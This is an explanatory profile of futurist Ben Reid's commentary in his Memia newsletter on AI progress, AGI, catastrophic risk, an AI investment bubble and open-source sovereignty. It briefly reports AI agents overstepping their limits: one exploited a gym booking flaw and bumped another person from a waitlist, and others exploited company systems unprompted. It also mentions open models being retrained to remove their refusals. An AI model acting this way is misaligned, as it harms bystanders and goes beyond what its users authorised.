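# Ben Reid on the pace of AI, AGI and catastrophic risk

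## Ben Reid, the Memia newsletter and how to read it

Ben Reid is a New Zealand technology futurist and strategy adviser who writes *Memia*, a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI) and other emerging technologies. There, and in talks, podcasts and a book, he has commented on how fast AI is advancing, whether machines will match or outdo human thinking, and how dangerous that might be. He writes as an observer, far from the American and Chinese companies that build the most capable models.

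Reid's first prominent role in the field was at the AI Forum NZ, a member-funded non-profit that promotes AI in New Zealand. The forum dates its founding to 2017. Reid was its founding executive director until 2019, according to a speakers' bureau page, Essential Talent's *Technology Futurist, AI Forum NZ Founder & Fast Forward Aotearoa Author*. In December 2019, NBR's *Trio of NZ business women lead AI in NZ* reported that Emma Naji, a computer scientist, had recently taken over. As director, Reid spoke publicly about the forum's large study, *Artificial intelligence shaping a future New Zealand*, in which the forum's chair promised "a strong call to action" on preparing the country for AI.

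In his book *Fast Forward Aotearoa*, Reid (2024) made a similar case at greater length. He argued that New Zealand (Aotearoa in Māori) should invest again in building technology at home, and he laid out a national strategy of "10 missions and 100 technology solutions". In the magazine profile *Here comes the future, ready or not*, Baker (2024) quoted Reid on political division and the damage that economic growth does to the planet: "The techno-optimist in me says that technology can fix this." Reid then imagined asking a future "GPT-7" to solve climate change. He said he would like to think this likely, but added that "until then hope is not a strategy".

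Reid also sells advice on AI. Essential Talent offers his keynotes, executive briefings, board workshops and continuing advisory work. In Memia's *Into 2026* (January 2026), he advertised AI strategy consulting and a set of tools for managing a company's AI investments, and explained that staying up to date "feeds into my public speaking and AI strategy engagements". Someone who sells briefings on rapid change benefits when audiences believe that change is rapid, which is a reason to look for his evidence but hardly proof of bias. Some of his comments also go against that interest, such as his complaint in issue 2026.31 of Memia (2026) about a "casino-type mentality" in the market for AI investments.

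The first issue of Memia went out on 15 January 2020 with about ten links. Six years later a typical issue had more than 150, and Reid counted more than 3,000 readers. Paying subscribers support the newsletter, which has no advertisements. Much of the newsletter is about AI, but it also covers robotics, biotechnology, geopolitics and climate. Reid particularly likes what he calls the "Philosophy of AI", meaning the future of a society that lives with machines at least as clever as people.

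### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Older New Zealand usage was looser. Digital.govt.nz's *Emerging tech artificial intelligence and what feeds it*, a blog post that featured Reid's talk on the AI Forum study, contrasted "applied" AI, built for a specific job such as steering a vehicle, with "generalised" AI, which in theory can handle any task. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. A forecast of AGI is therefore a weaker claim than a forecast of superintelligence, and someone may accept the first but doubt the second.

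Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Issue 2026.32 of Memia (2026) included a small example from Australia of alignment failing. A man asked an AI agent to book him into a gym class. Agents carry out tasks in many steps, using software tools and with little supervision. This one found a flaw in the booking software, reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another person from the waiting list to improve the man's position.

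Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a vast scale, and existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. A cyberattack that cut off a continent's electricity for months would be catastrophic but not existential, because people could recover from it.

Accelerationism, often shortened to e/acc, is the view that people should speed up technological progress, especially in AI. A pause is a deliberate halt or delay in developing the most capable AI models, by one company or by agreement among several. Many views fall between the two. In mid-2026, for example, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, covered by Memia, that asked for the means to coordinate a slowdown but not for the slowdown itself. Reid's call for New Zealand to adopt AI faster is not accelerationism in this sense, because a country can adopt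 existing technology sooner while leading companies develop new models more slowly.

### A neutral tool, seen from far away

In the January 2026 post, Reid set out his editorial stance that "most raw technologies" are neutral tools that people can use for good or bad ends, which he sums up as "Judge the user, not the tech." A few lines later he wrote that closed American models embed American values and "open" Chinese models embed Chinese ones, which implies that finished models, unlike most raw technologies, are not quite neutral. He sees running fully open-source AI on one's own machines as the only way to neutrality, but concedes that such systems trail the frontier.

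The maxim "judge the user" is harder to apply to AI agents. The man in Australia wanted a gym class and never asked for a break-in, so judging him does not help much. The maxim works when a person chose the harm, but much of the worry about alignment concerns harm that no one chose, and the January post offers little guidance on such cases.

Reid wrote that on most issues he likes "asking rhetorical questions rather than taking hard ethical stances". This makes him awkward to cite, because a rhetorical question suggests an answer without quite committing its author to it, and anyone who rewrites it as a statement adds that commitment. He does sometimes take a firm position. In issue 2026.27 of Memia (2026), he urged countries outside the United States and China to "invest deeply" in fully open-source AI, a message he said he keeps "shouting from the rooftops". His concern there is technological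 sovereignty, the ability of a person, firm or country to run its technology without depending on foreign companies or states.

Reid also presents himself as an outsider. He described himself as a "bungee" stretched between New Zealand and the AI industries of Silicon Valley and China, and wrote that there is "very little" discussion of his subjects in New Zealand's media. The second claim is somewhat overstated. The public broadcaster RNZ interviewed Reid about AI around the time of the book, and the business news site BusinessDesk had him on its podcast twice. BusinessDesk had labelled him "New Zealand's Leading Futurist", which Reid called "a clear case of the blind leading the blind" in a roundup of his media appearances for Memia (2023). More recently, *academyEX flags AI tension as systems grow autonomous* (Salivio, 2026) covered a briefing in which Frances Valintine, founder of the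 New Zealand education company academyEX, described a widening split between people who push AI as far as possible and people who want limits. These are only a few items, so Reid may still be right about the mainstream press.

Reid's distance is also a limitation. He relies on what he can "glean from the public domain internet", so his comments on AI companies are a well-read outsider's interpretation of published news, not testimony about what goes on inside them.

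### Which words are Reid's

Since 2025, much of Memia has come from software. In *Introducing Memia Sensorium*, Reid (2025) offered paying subscribers an early version of Sensorium, a suite of AI tools he had been developing to "separate the signal from the noise". By January 2026, Sensorium was sorting and summarising stories for the newsletter. Reid had at one point been spending more than 16 hours a week on each issue, and automation cut that to five or six. He acknowledged a "hallucination risk", the risk that AI models produce fluent but false statements, and admitted that the newsletter had gone "wide and shallow". For 2026, he planned to rely more on machine summaries and keep a human-written section called "Picks of the week".

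By the summer the operation had grown again. A notice in issue 2026.32, from August, says that AI agents had taken in more than 70 news feeds, scanned about 3,733 articles and produced about 255 items. The article count had been about 4,309 in issue 2026.30 and about 3,165 in issue 2026.31 of Memia (2026). If Reid still spent six hours on an issue, he had less than a minute and a half for each of the 255 items. The notice tells readers to "expect errors, hallucinations, tics" and to click through to the original articles. It also says the agents helped to "curate" the items, so a story's inclusion in Memia is weak evidence that Reid thinks it important.

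The picks no longer look entirely human-written. Like the items lower down, many of the picks in issue 2026.32 have a headline, a summary, a link to the original article and a link to further analysis in Sensorium. After the picks, Reid introduces the rest of the issue as "lightly edited AI-generated summaries and occasional commentary from here". The picks have no label showing whether he wrote them. The phrase "from here" could suggest that he did, but the notice at the top covers the whole issue.

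One of those picks concerns a column by Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the American news company Axios. In *The age of post-processable velocity*, VandeHei (2026) used the title phrase for change so fast that no "individual, company, market or government" can fully absorb it and respond in real time. The Memia item opens with a short summary that credits him with the phrase and stays close to his definition, although it replaces his list with "any organisation". The sentences around the quoted phrase are most likely machine-written.

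In the next passage, "we" have entered an era in which six-month plans are "about as useful as a paper map in a hurricane". This reads like VandeHei speaking, but the simile is not in the edition of the column that Axios emailed to its readers on 9 August. It could come from the web version that Memia links to, which has a different title, or the software could have made it up in VandeHei's voice. It would be unsafe to attribute the simile to VandeHei, and even less safe to attribute it to Reid.

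The item then lists VandeHei's advice fairly accurately: make moves you will not regret, rethink every month, simplify, and keep improving your sources of information. It adds "(cf. Sensorium)" after the last of these, though VandeHei did not mention Sensorium. Either Reid added a plug for his own product while editing or the software did it for him, and readers can't tell which from the text. The summary closes with a prediction that the institutions best placed for the coming decade will be those that have "learned to operate without" a five-year plan. VandeHei did call planning over months or years "hard, if not silly", but he also wrote, "I'm not suggesting that strategy is dead", and advised leaders to keep "strong directions". The summary dropped this important qualification, although Reid had written in Memia a few weeks earlier that his thesis for the newsletter and Sensorium was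 to "compress as much as possible, but minimise lossiness".

The voice changes below the links, where a comment begins "Truth in here, with profound implications". The writer describes strategy as something that organisations must now do continuously, asks whether we need "organisational form" any more, with two question marks, and then warns against underestimating "the inertia inside organisations". The comment's position, chatty tone and rhetorical question all suggest that Reid wrote it. On this evidence, he sees some truth in VandeHei's argument, raises the possibility that companies will no longer need organisational form without asserting it, and suspects that most organisations will carry on much as before.

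A passage's position is a useful clue to whether Reid or the machine wrote it, but not a rule. In the same issue, an item on Australian guidance about foreign control of AI suppliers has the remark "*Finally* somebody noticed…" above the link, where the machine's summary would normally end, but the tone is surely Reid's. An item about OpenAI halting work on a model is harder to judge. It ends with the question "Genuine safety governance or strategic positioning?" just before a list of press coverage. Reid may well have written that, though a summariser that had picked up the newsletter's style might also have produced it.

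The sentences in the weekly issues that are safest to attribute to Reid are those he marks as his own opinion, as when he opens a comment in issue 2026.31 with "My cynical 2¢" or writes "personally I'm unconvinced". Unsigned comments below the links are almost as safe. A machine summary can show what news Memia presented to its readers, but the original article is a better source for what happened, and the summary is very weak evidence of what Reid thinks. Longer work under his own name raises fewer of these doubts, including interviews and essays such as Reid (2026), his contribution to *Changing Paradigms*, a collection for New Zealand charities and businesses. The 2024 annual review also predates the automated summaries, which Reid developed during 2025.

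## The 2024 annual review: faster progress and the approach of AGI

On 23 December 2024 Reid published his yearly roundup, *Memia year in review 2024: counting the OOMs to Foom*, in Memia. The post is mostly about AI, but also covers rockets, robots and films. Reid labelled a few passages as chatbot summaries.

Reid set out his main themes near the top of the review. He wrote that the "marginal cost of intelligence", roughly the price of getting a machine to do one more piece of mental work, "keeps falling exponentially", while the rate at which the best models improve "keeps increasing exponentially". He said the militarisation of AI is "happening rapidly", and that countries outside the US-China rivalry are "just bystanders" unless they can coordinate. He also wrote that existential concerns "abound", both about the near term and about whatever follows AGI.

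Reid wrote that the scaling laws of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, "appear to be hitting a ceiling", though he saw other ways to keep scaling. One was the "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had just announced one, o3, which scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Reid called it "As close to 'AGI' as anyone has measured yet".

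Reid could point to recent examples of militarisation. Anthropic had agreed to supply its Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies, and Meta's Llama 3 was turning up in Chinese military applications. The term "bystanders" is fair for countries that want to build the most capable models, but less so for those content to use slightly older ones. The research group Epoch AI found in its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier.

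### Counting the OOMs

Reid took his title from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI smarter than people. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series that Reid called the "Mindbomb of the year". Pandey (2024), in *Axios AM*, found the series useful but warned that it "relies on lots of speculation and projection".

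An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a tenfold change. Aschenbrenner counted OOMs of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it. He estimated that the computing power behind the largest models grows by about half an OOM a year and that better algorithms contribute another half. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. Because OOMs are logarithms, one adds them where one would otherwise multiply:

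- One year: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 OOM, which is 3.16 × 3.16, or about 10 times.
- Four years: 4 × 1 = 4 OOMs, which is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000 times.

Aschenbrenner expected AI to improve as much in the four years after 2023 as it had between GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, and GPT-4, which could pass professional exams. He therefore called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

The arithmetic is correct, but a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute does not make a model 10,000 times as capable. Only the comparison with the earlier jump connects the calculation to AGI. The calculation also leaves out what Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", the gains from giving a model tools or time to think, which he found harder to quantify. And it assumes that both trends continue. If algorithmic gains slowed to a quarter of an OOM a year, effective compute would grow by 3 OOMs in four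 years, or 1,000 times instead of 10,000.

Electricity could slow the other half. One example in Reid's review is the Memphis data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to one analysis, the site would need up to 200 megawatts by the end of 2024, but the local grid could provide only 8. Reid estimated that 14 mobile gas generators had raised the total to about 32.

Spending on compute has kept growing so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the annual growth at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, compared with Aschenbrenner's 3.2-fold. Spending is an imperfect proxy, since a dollar buys more computing each year and some of that computing serves customers instead of training new models. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later scoring of the essay's dated forecasts, judged them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The link between compute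 and AGI is still the weaker part of the argument. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the case for AGI's imminence rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny, and a good forecasting record on data centres does not answer that objection.

The other half of Reid's title, "Foom", is slang for a sudden, self-reinforcing jump in AI capability. Tenfold growth every year is very steep, but it is not a foom, because the growth rate stays the same. A foom would require AI to speed up its own improvement. Aschenbrenner thought this would happen within the decade, once companies could run automated AI researchers in enormous data centres. Reid has since used the word more loosely. Issue 2026.32 of Memia has an animation of AI agents' text output overtaking that of all 8.3 billion people, with the aside "Log scale on the Y axis… Foom". Such a chart shows that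 people are using AI much more, but not that AI is improving itself.

### No date for AGI

Reid borrowed Aschenbrenner's phrase and leaned mildly towards his acceleration thesis, but did not endorse his forecast. In the 2024 Memia review, he wrote "If it turns out his acceleration thesis is correct", adding in brackets "obviously I sit on the fence but lean towards foom", meaning rapid acceleration. This does not commit him to AGI in 2027 or any other year.

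He then said that he was "not entirely convinced", mostly for political reasons. Aschenbrenner wanted the US government to take effective control of the most advanced AI development and ban open-source research at the frontier, to win a race against China. Reid answered that most people live in neither country and do not want to be subject to Washington, and that Aschenbrenner was "starry-eyed" about American democracy. Reid thought superintelligence might well push the United States towards authoritarian rule. He also sketched an alternative future in which a few giant technology companies keep control of superintelligence and outgrow national governments.

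Only one of Reid's objections concerned the forecast itself. He noted that Aschenbrenner had spent most of his short career in what might be an investment bubble, so the trend could turn out to be "just another logistic S-curve". Such growth looks exponential at first and then levels off, and nobody can tell during the steep part whether growth will level off. Reid also leaned towards foom, but he did not say how much weight each view deserved.

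Reid gave no date or probability of his own for AGI in the review. He cited a Citibank analyst's report that predicted AGI by 2029 and superintelligence just after 2030, but only to explain a joke. His closest statement to a timeline was that "Horizon 3 is now 2 years away for any knowledge-related function". In business planning, Horizon 3 is the most distant of three periods, often five or more years away. Reid was telling managers to plan for upheaval in office work much sooner than they were used to, which is different from predicting a machine that can do most intellectual work. The two years have now passed, and the remark is too vague to judge right or wrong.

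Reid gave no date for AGI in his January 2026 post on Memia either. He may have offered one in a talk or in one of several hundred weekly issues, but his reluctance looks deliberate. In the 2024 review he called AGI "nebulous" and said the laboratories were racing towards it, "whatever that means". A year earlier, in Memia (2023), he wrote that he generally refrained from predictions in his annual posts, though he made several in that one. He predicted that OpenAI might announce in 2024 that it had achieved AGI, by which time the term would be so diluted that people would "just look up briefly and carry on". OpenAI made no such announcement that year. The prediction was about marketing, so it is little guide to when Reid expects AGI itself.

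### A successor to humanity

On the existential theme, Reid asked what sort of successor to humanity a posthuman AI would make, and whether people can "even hope to 'align' it" with what they value. The first question presupposes that AI will succeed humanity, and the word "even" in the second suggests that he expects the answer to be no. The idea of a successor may come partly from Dan Faggella's podcast series *Worthy Successor*, which Reid praised in the same review and in which thinkers discuss what sort of superintelligence would deserve to inherit the future.

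He was more direct in the section on AI safety. He wrote that he had tried to keep "AI doomer narratives" out of the weekly newsletter, but that superintelligence "*could* definitely be an existential event for humanity". This wording expresses confidence that the danger is possible but leaves open how likely it is. He compared people trying to align a superintelligence to the bacteria in our stomachs trying to align humans, and called the relationship "an evolved symbiosis".

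Alignment is less hopeless than the comparison with gut bacteria makes it look, because developers choose what an AI system learns from and what they reward it for. That gives people a kind of influence, however imperfectly they use it, that bacteria never had over us. The comparison is even weaker as a reason not to worry. Gut bacteria do well out of us, but they and humans adapted to each other over a very long time, and a superintelligence that arrived in a foom would have no such history with us.

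Reid's tone had changed since the 2023 review, in which he agreed with Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist, that the supposed dangers were "way too theoretical and abstract", and added that if they did prove real, open-source development was the only long-term remedy. By the end of 2024 he was treating an existential event as a real possibility. He had not turned against the technology, and although he leaned towards expecting foom, he was not an accelerationist either. The same review includes his short "Symbiopian Manifesto", which rejects both "unconstrained technological acceleration" and "rigid biological conservatism" and calls for people and technology to evolve together.

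### Cheaper and faster since 2024

Later measurements also show falling costs. Looking back on 2025, Epoch AI concluded that if recent trends hold, anything AI can do today will soon be very cheap.

How fast the price falls depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study of mathematics tests in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one and 3.2-fold on another. Reid was right that prices were falling, and "exponentially" is a reasonable word for all of these rates.

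A company's AI bill can rise even as the price of each task falls. If the price falls tenfold and the company runs 50 times as many tasks, it pays five times as much. Reid had predicted in 2023 that the cost of using AI would go up, and by mid-2026 many customers would have agreed. Issue 2026.22 of Memia (2026) covered what it called "token shock". Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. Microsoft had cancelled most of its licences for Anthropic's coding tool, and one unnamed company had run up a bill of US$500 million in a month after forgetting to set limits. Reid attributed part of the shock to AI companies withdrawing their subsidies.

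His second theme, that improvement itself keeps speeding up, is harder to test because the wording allows two readings. Reid may have meant only that anything that doubles at regular intervals improves by a larger amount each time, or he may have meant that the doublings are coming closer together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tracked the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and its original research found a doubling every seven months. That is about 3.3-fold a year, close to half an OOM, and a steady doubling at that rate fits only the first reading. In *Live with Bernard Hickey and Ben Reid on Citrini's AI report*, Reid gave the doubling time on air as "0.7 months", which would imply growth of more than 100,000-fold a year, and he added a written correction.

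Some evidence also supports the stronger reading. In the same research, METR noted that the doubling may have sped up in 2024, the year Reid was reviewing. However, one year is a short time from which to infer a lasting change, and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so faster doubling there does not necessarily mean faster progress in other kinds of work.

### Fast models, slow organisations

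Reid has continued to write about rapid progress in 2026. In his January post he wrote that capabilities had "stepped up another noticeable notch" with two models released late in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex, and he urged readers to start building their own software with such tools. He offered no test results. His impression is that of someone who writes code with AI most weeks, so it is some evidence about programming but weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

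Reid has never assumed that the rest of the economy moves at this speed. In the 2024 review he observed that the technology industry was moving "at a far faster pace than any other part of society", and regretted that few organisations were willing to experiment enough to benefit. He also highlighted Dario Amodei's idea of the "marginal returns to intelligence". Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that once intelligence is plentiful, other things limit what it can achieve, and that the useful question is which ones. Reid cited a study of 4,867 software developers at three companies, in which those with access to an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, a substantial gain but far less than a tenfold increase.

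Reid returned to the gap in August 2026, in his comment on VandeHei's "post-processable velocity". He suggested that "protocols coordinating individual+AI actions" might replace organisations, but said most organisations "just want to continue doing what they've always done". If he is right about inertia, AI could pass any reasonable test for AGI while most offices carry on much as before, at least for a while.

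How long this takes matters a good deal for jobs, and Reid has been less clear about it. In his summary of the conversation with Hickey, a New Zealand journalist, he described a "radical repricing of intelligence", from hours of human work to millions of tokens. He said this might bring mass white-collar job losses and economic collapse, though he also saw reasons for optimism. He added that New Zealand needed to prepare its labour market "sharpish". Slow organisations would give the country more time to prepare, unless new firms built around AI take their customers first.

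## The AI Corner interview: the singularity, an AI bubble and who controls the technology

Reid discussed accelerating technology again in a 57-minute interview with Mike Bayly, host of *The AI Corner*, a New Zealand podcast about AI in business. Reid republished the interview, episode 41, on his own site. Memia's *Futurist Ben Reid on the AI bubble, open source, and NZ's future* has a description and timed chapters, but no transcript or date. The interview was online by 25 May 2026, though Bayly may have recorded it well before. The description includes several of Reid's conclusions but hardly any of his reasons. He gave some of his reasons in a press interview in December 2025 and on his own podcast in mid-2026.

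### Kurzweil's singularity and Reid's evolution

The singularity is a predicted point at which technology changes too fast for people to foresee what follows. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who popularised the idea, wrote in *The Singularity* that most inventors fail because the market is not ready for what they have built. This problem led him to model how technologies such as computers develop over time, and from there to the idea of the singularity.

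His argument depends on growth being exponential, which would make a straight-line projection from the recent past far too low. Kurzweil expected human and machine intelligence to merge, and called the result "the cutting edge of evolution on our planet".

Kurzweil was a pivotal influence on Reid and shaped his view that exponential technology would transform society and the economy, according to a short interview summary on the page for *The AI Corner* in Rephonic, a podcast database. These are not Reid's words, but they fit the chapter list, in which Kurzweil comes straight after Reid's early computing and science fiction.

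The next six minutes of the interview are titled "Is the singularity scary or exciting?" Neither the description nor the Rephonic summary includes Reid's answer. His 2024 review allowed for both feelings, but it doesn't show what he told Bayly.

In his more recent writing, Reid treats intelligence as one useful trait that selection might stop favouring, whereas Kurzweil sees evolution as heading towards greater intelligence. In issue 2026.31 of Memia, Reid wrote that his main mental model of AI "remains Darwinian evolution", with raw intelligence "just one parameter" among the many that decide what survives. He suggested that one could equally argue that AI is reaching a plateau where more intelligence brings only marginal gains. Energy efficiency, decentralisation or public acceptance might then matter more.

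This is hard to reconcile with his lean towards foom in 2024, though he offered the plateau only as a possibility. The argument also overlooks that intelligence, unlike most traits, can improve the others. For example, engineers can use a cleverer model to design more efficient chips.

Another chapter of the interview is titled "Technology speciation and homo capitalists". In biology, speciation is one species becoming two. Reid may have meant that technology is turning into a new species, or that people are dividing into different kinds. The idea of technology as a species appears outside his work in *Top Down Intelligent Design*, a post on the website for the book *Plato and the Nerd*. The post describes "technospecies" that reproduce or die out and evolve together with human culture. A phone design, for instance, spreads when people buy and copy it, and disappears when they stop. This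 can happen without the phone having any goals, so the comparison alone does not establish whether AI would compete with people.

### The bubble

According to the description, Reid predicted "an imminent AI investment correction", meaning a fall in the value of AI companies. He had made the same prediction, with a date, in December 2025. In *The impact on NZ if the AI bubble bursts*, Greive (2025) quoted Reid as saying "it's hard to believe it's not going to pop any day now". Reid also told Greive that AI was a transformative technology, but that investment had probably got ahead of adoption.

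The two views are compatible because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect, while a model's ability depends on chips, algorithms and engineers. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre. It needs $3 billion a year from customers to repay its lenders, but earns only $1 billion and goes bankrupt. Another company then buys the site for $2 billion. The lenders lose most of their money, but the computers work as well as before, and the new owner can make a profit at the same prices because it has far less money to recover.

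Reid had this kind of aftermath in mind when he asked Greive's readers to imagine intelligence becoming "abundantly cheap" in 2026 because data centres urgently needed work for their idle chips. He also thought a crash would help New Zealand technology firms, which had been competing for staff and capital against start-ups with plenty of venture money. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, is similarly relaxed about the long run. He argued in *Frothiness and the Future* that the benefits of bubbles are more than a silver lining because they drive humanity forward.

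The usual precedents are the American railways and the dotcom boom, both of which left useful infrastructure behind. AI chips don't last nearly as long as a railway. Greive noted that heavy use can wear them out in as little as a couple of years. A crash could also cut off the money for training new models. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicted nearly the opposite of Reid's cheap intelligence: American AI companies might shrink and raise their prices until the technology was too expensive to spread widely. Reid's scenario is more plausible for existing openly released models, since anyone with spare chips can run them. There is less reason to expect better models soon after a crash.

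By mid-2026 Reid had some evidence for a bubble. DSHR's Blog (2026) relayed an analysis of first-quarter company results in which Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia together reported US$69.2 billion of income from outside their normal operations, much of it paper gains on investments they could not easily sell. These gains raised the quarterly earnings of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by about 12%, so rising valuations were producing profits that seemed to justify high valuations.

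Reid was also suspicious of the stock market listings that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing. Index funds, which many pension savers hold, have to buy the shares in an index whatever they cost. Nasdaq had changed its rules so that SpaceX could join the Nasdaq 100 only 15 days after listing, when perhaps 5% of its shares would be on sale. In issue 2026.22 of Memia, Reid set out two theses. Either AI would concentrate wealth and power in a few American firms, or the listings were financial engineering that would leave ordinary savers with the losses. He asked what anyone who believed the second thesis could do about it, but did not choose between the two.

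Reid complained in December that spending had outrun adoption, but adoption then grew very quickly. According to the same issue, Anthropic's annualised revenue was above US$47 billion, about five times its level at the end of 2025. Much of the growth came from its coding agent. However, the company had turned an operating profit in only one quarter, and investors had just valued it at US$965 billion.

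Shares in AI infrastructure companies fell sharply in July, in a partial correction. The hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay gave Reid's 2024 review its title, shrank from a peak of US$45 billion to roughly US$10 billion. The fund had borrowed heavily to make its bets. Reid quoted another technology writer, Azeem Azhar, who argued that the collapse did not disprove Aschenbrenner's thesis about AI. Azhar is right, because a temporary fall in prices can ruin a fund with enough debt even if its forecast later comes true.

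The July fall was not the crash Reid had predicted, and he did not treat it as one. In August he wrote "Bring on the bubble 'pop'", eight months after saying it might come any day. Spending had continued, and Nvidia was arranging new ways to finance it. In *The Capex Train Keeps Rolling*, Thompson wrote that AI ought to pay for itself if it is so valuable, "but that hasn't happened yet", and warned that Nvidia's scheme would widen the damage from any crash. Reid was wrong about the timing of the correction but may yet be right that one will come. He set no deadline, so his forecast cannot be proved wrong.

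The glut of idle chips has not arrived either. Memia's August summary of an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz put the price of renting an Nvidia H100 chip at about US$2.50 an hour, up 40% since November. Competition made AI cheap instead. Running one standard set of tests cost about US$72 on V4 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and US$3,753 on Anthropic's Claude Opus, which scored only six points higher.

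### Overhyped agents

The interview's longest chapter, "Why AI agents are overhyped", runs about nine minutes. The description repeats the claim but gives no argument for it. "Overhyped" could mean that agents hardly work, or that they work but salespeople promise too much. The missing date also matters, because agents improved a lot in a short time.

In *Agents Over Bubbles*, Thompson dated the change to late 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex became able to check their own work. He argued that AI was not in a bubble, largely because one person can direct several agents at once, so demand for computing can grow without many new users. If Thompson is right, he has answered both of Reid's sceptical claims. But a correction becomes more likely if agents disappoint, because much of the expected demand would disappear.

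Some companies did buy agents before they knew what to do with them. Issue 2026.22 of Memia reported that Amazon had ranked employees by their use of its AI coding platform. Workers gave agents pointless tasks to raise their scores, and Amazon scrapped the ranking. Heavy use therefore doesn't prove that agents are valuable. An MIT study from July 2025, famous for claiming that 95% of organisations had got "zero return" from generative AI, also needs careful reading. It came out before the late-2025 agents, and Sources' *No one knows how the AI bubble will pop* described it as more nuanced than the headlines.

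By mid-2026 agents could do substantial work, particularly in software. Alibaba demonstrated a model that worked on code for 16 days without human direction. Other agents had found and exploited unknown flaws in real companies' systems without being asked. In Memia's *Tom Barraclough*, an episode of Reid's own podcast, Barraclough described using Claude to search a set of government guidelines and draft a new technical standard, with citations to the source text. Barraclough, a researcher and former lawyer who sells the software that organised the guidelines, said a new draft would now take an afternoon instead of nine months. Reid replied that a coding agent could produce 30 alternatives "in a few minutes".

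That reply suggests Reid finds agents useful, and he relies on them to compile his newsletter. His claim that agents are overhyped now looks wrong if he meant their ability to write software, but more reasonable if he meant that companies paid for them without a clear purpose.

### Sovereignty and open source

In the interview, Reid argued that Western nations have "surrendered sovereignty to hyperscale cloud providers", companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rent out computing from enormous data centres. The relevant chapter also mentions "tech feudalism", which generally means an economy in which a few platform owners collect rent from everyone who depends on them, much as lords did from their tenants.

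The worry is reasonable. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, accused the United States of using its control of global infrastructure to punish those who defy its interests. In August, Reid welcomed Australian guidance on foreign control of AI suppliers, which came months after Washington restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models. But "surrendered" is a strong word, because governments can still regulate cloud companies or move their data elsewhere, although moving may be slow and expensive.

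Reid's remedy was investment in open source, which he also urges in Memia and which the description calls "the only path forward". Rephonic's summary adds local skills and a wider choice of computing suppliers, which makes the plan more practical. In issue 2026.32 of Memia, a comment that is almost certainly Reid's called the Australian guidance "institutional theatre" unless the country also had a credible AI industry or made open source mandatory. He was gloomier about regulation in issue 2026.31, where he wrote that the best a small country could probably hope for was a right to repair devices and rules that made technology platforms support open-source hardware and software, and that old trade agreements might block even that.

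Most of the "open" models now available are open-weight, not fully open source. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers a model has learned, can run the model. Full open source would also include what others need to inspect and rebuild it, such as the training code and data. Reid drew this distinction in the Barraclough conversation, and compared today's closed models to Windows and macOS and the open ones to the many versions of Linux. Open weights still offer some protection. DSHR's Blog summarised a paper which argued that a government has the most control when it holds the weights, because no supplier can take the model away.

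A supplier of open models can still decline to release its next one. Reid said the "counterweight" to American companies came mainly from Chinese ones, and by August some people in China were discussing a ban on exporting models. If those releases stopped, a country that relied on Chinese weights would keep its current model but fall further behind every month. Reid estimated that open models trailed the frontier by about four months, in line with an Epoch AI figure. He had also published an estimate of eight to ten months based on private tests, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on.

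Barraclough doubted that a government could build a sovereign model. The government would need money, skilled people, computing power and lawful data, as well as political agreement on what the model may output. He called getting all of this right a "one in a million perfect shot". He added that even a perfect New Zealand model would not bring sovereignty if nobody in the country knew how to use it.

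Reid answered by talking about people rather than countries. "Agency, to be honest, is the control plane that I'm most interested in", he said. In computer networks, the control plane is the part that decides where traffic goes. He worried that people are becoming "almost devices attached to these models", and asked how an individual could keep any balance with something so much more powerful. He had already published an essay, *From AI Situational Awareness to Agency*, in March 2026. Its title suggests his interest in agency, but only paying subscribers can read his argument, because the public opening just introduces the collection he wrote the essay for.

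He also called nation states "almost" legacy technologies and wanted teams in small countries to work together across borders. But training a competitive model is expensive, and states are among the few bodies outside the technology industry that could pay for it. Reid mentioned research on decentralised training, which would spread the work over many computers, but he did not explain who would fund it.

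### Models that nobody can recall

The main advantage of open models, that Washington cannot switch off a New Zealand ministry's copy, also leads to the main objection to them, because nobody can switch off a criminal's copy either. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or cut off a customer. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, they can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Deep View, an AI newsletter, listed weaker guardrails among the security risks of cheap Chinese models.

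Reid partly answered Barraclough while discussing Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first considered too dangerous for general release. He called that idea "absolutely ludicrous". In his view, such a model briefly favours attackers because it finds many more unknown software flaws, but that advantage disappears within about four months. He conceded that the leading laboratories might extend that period.

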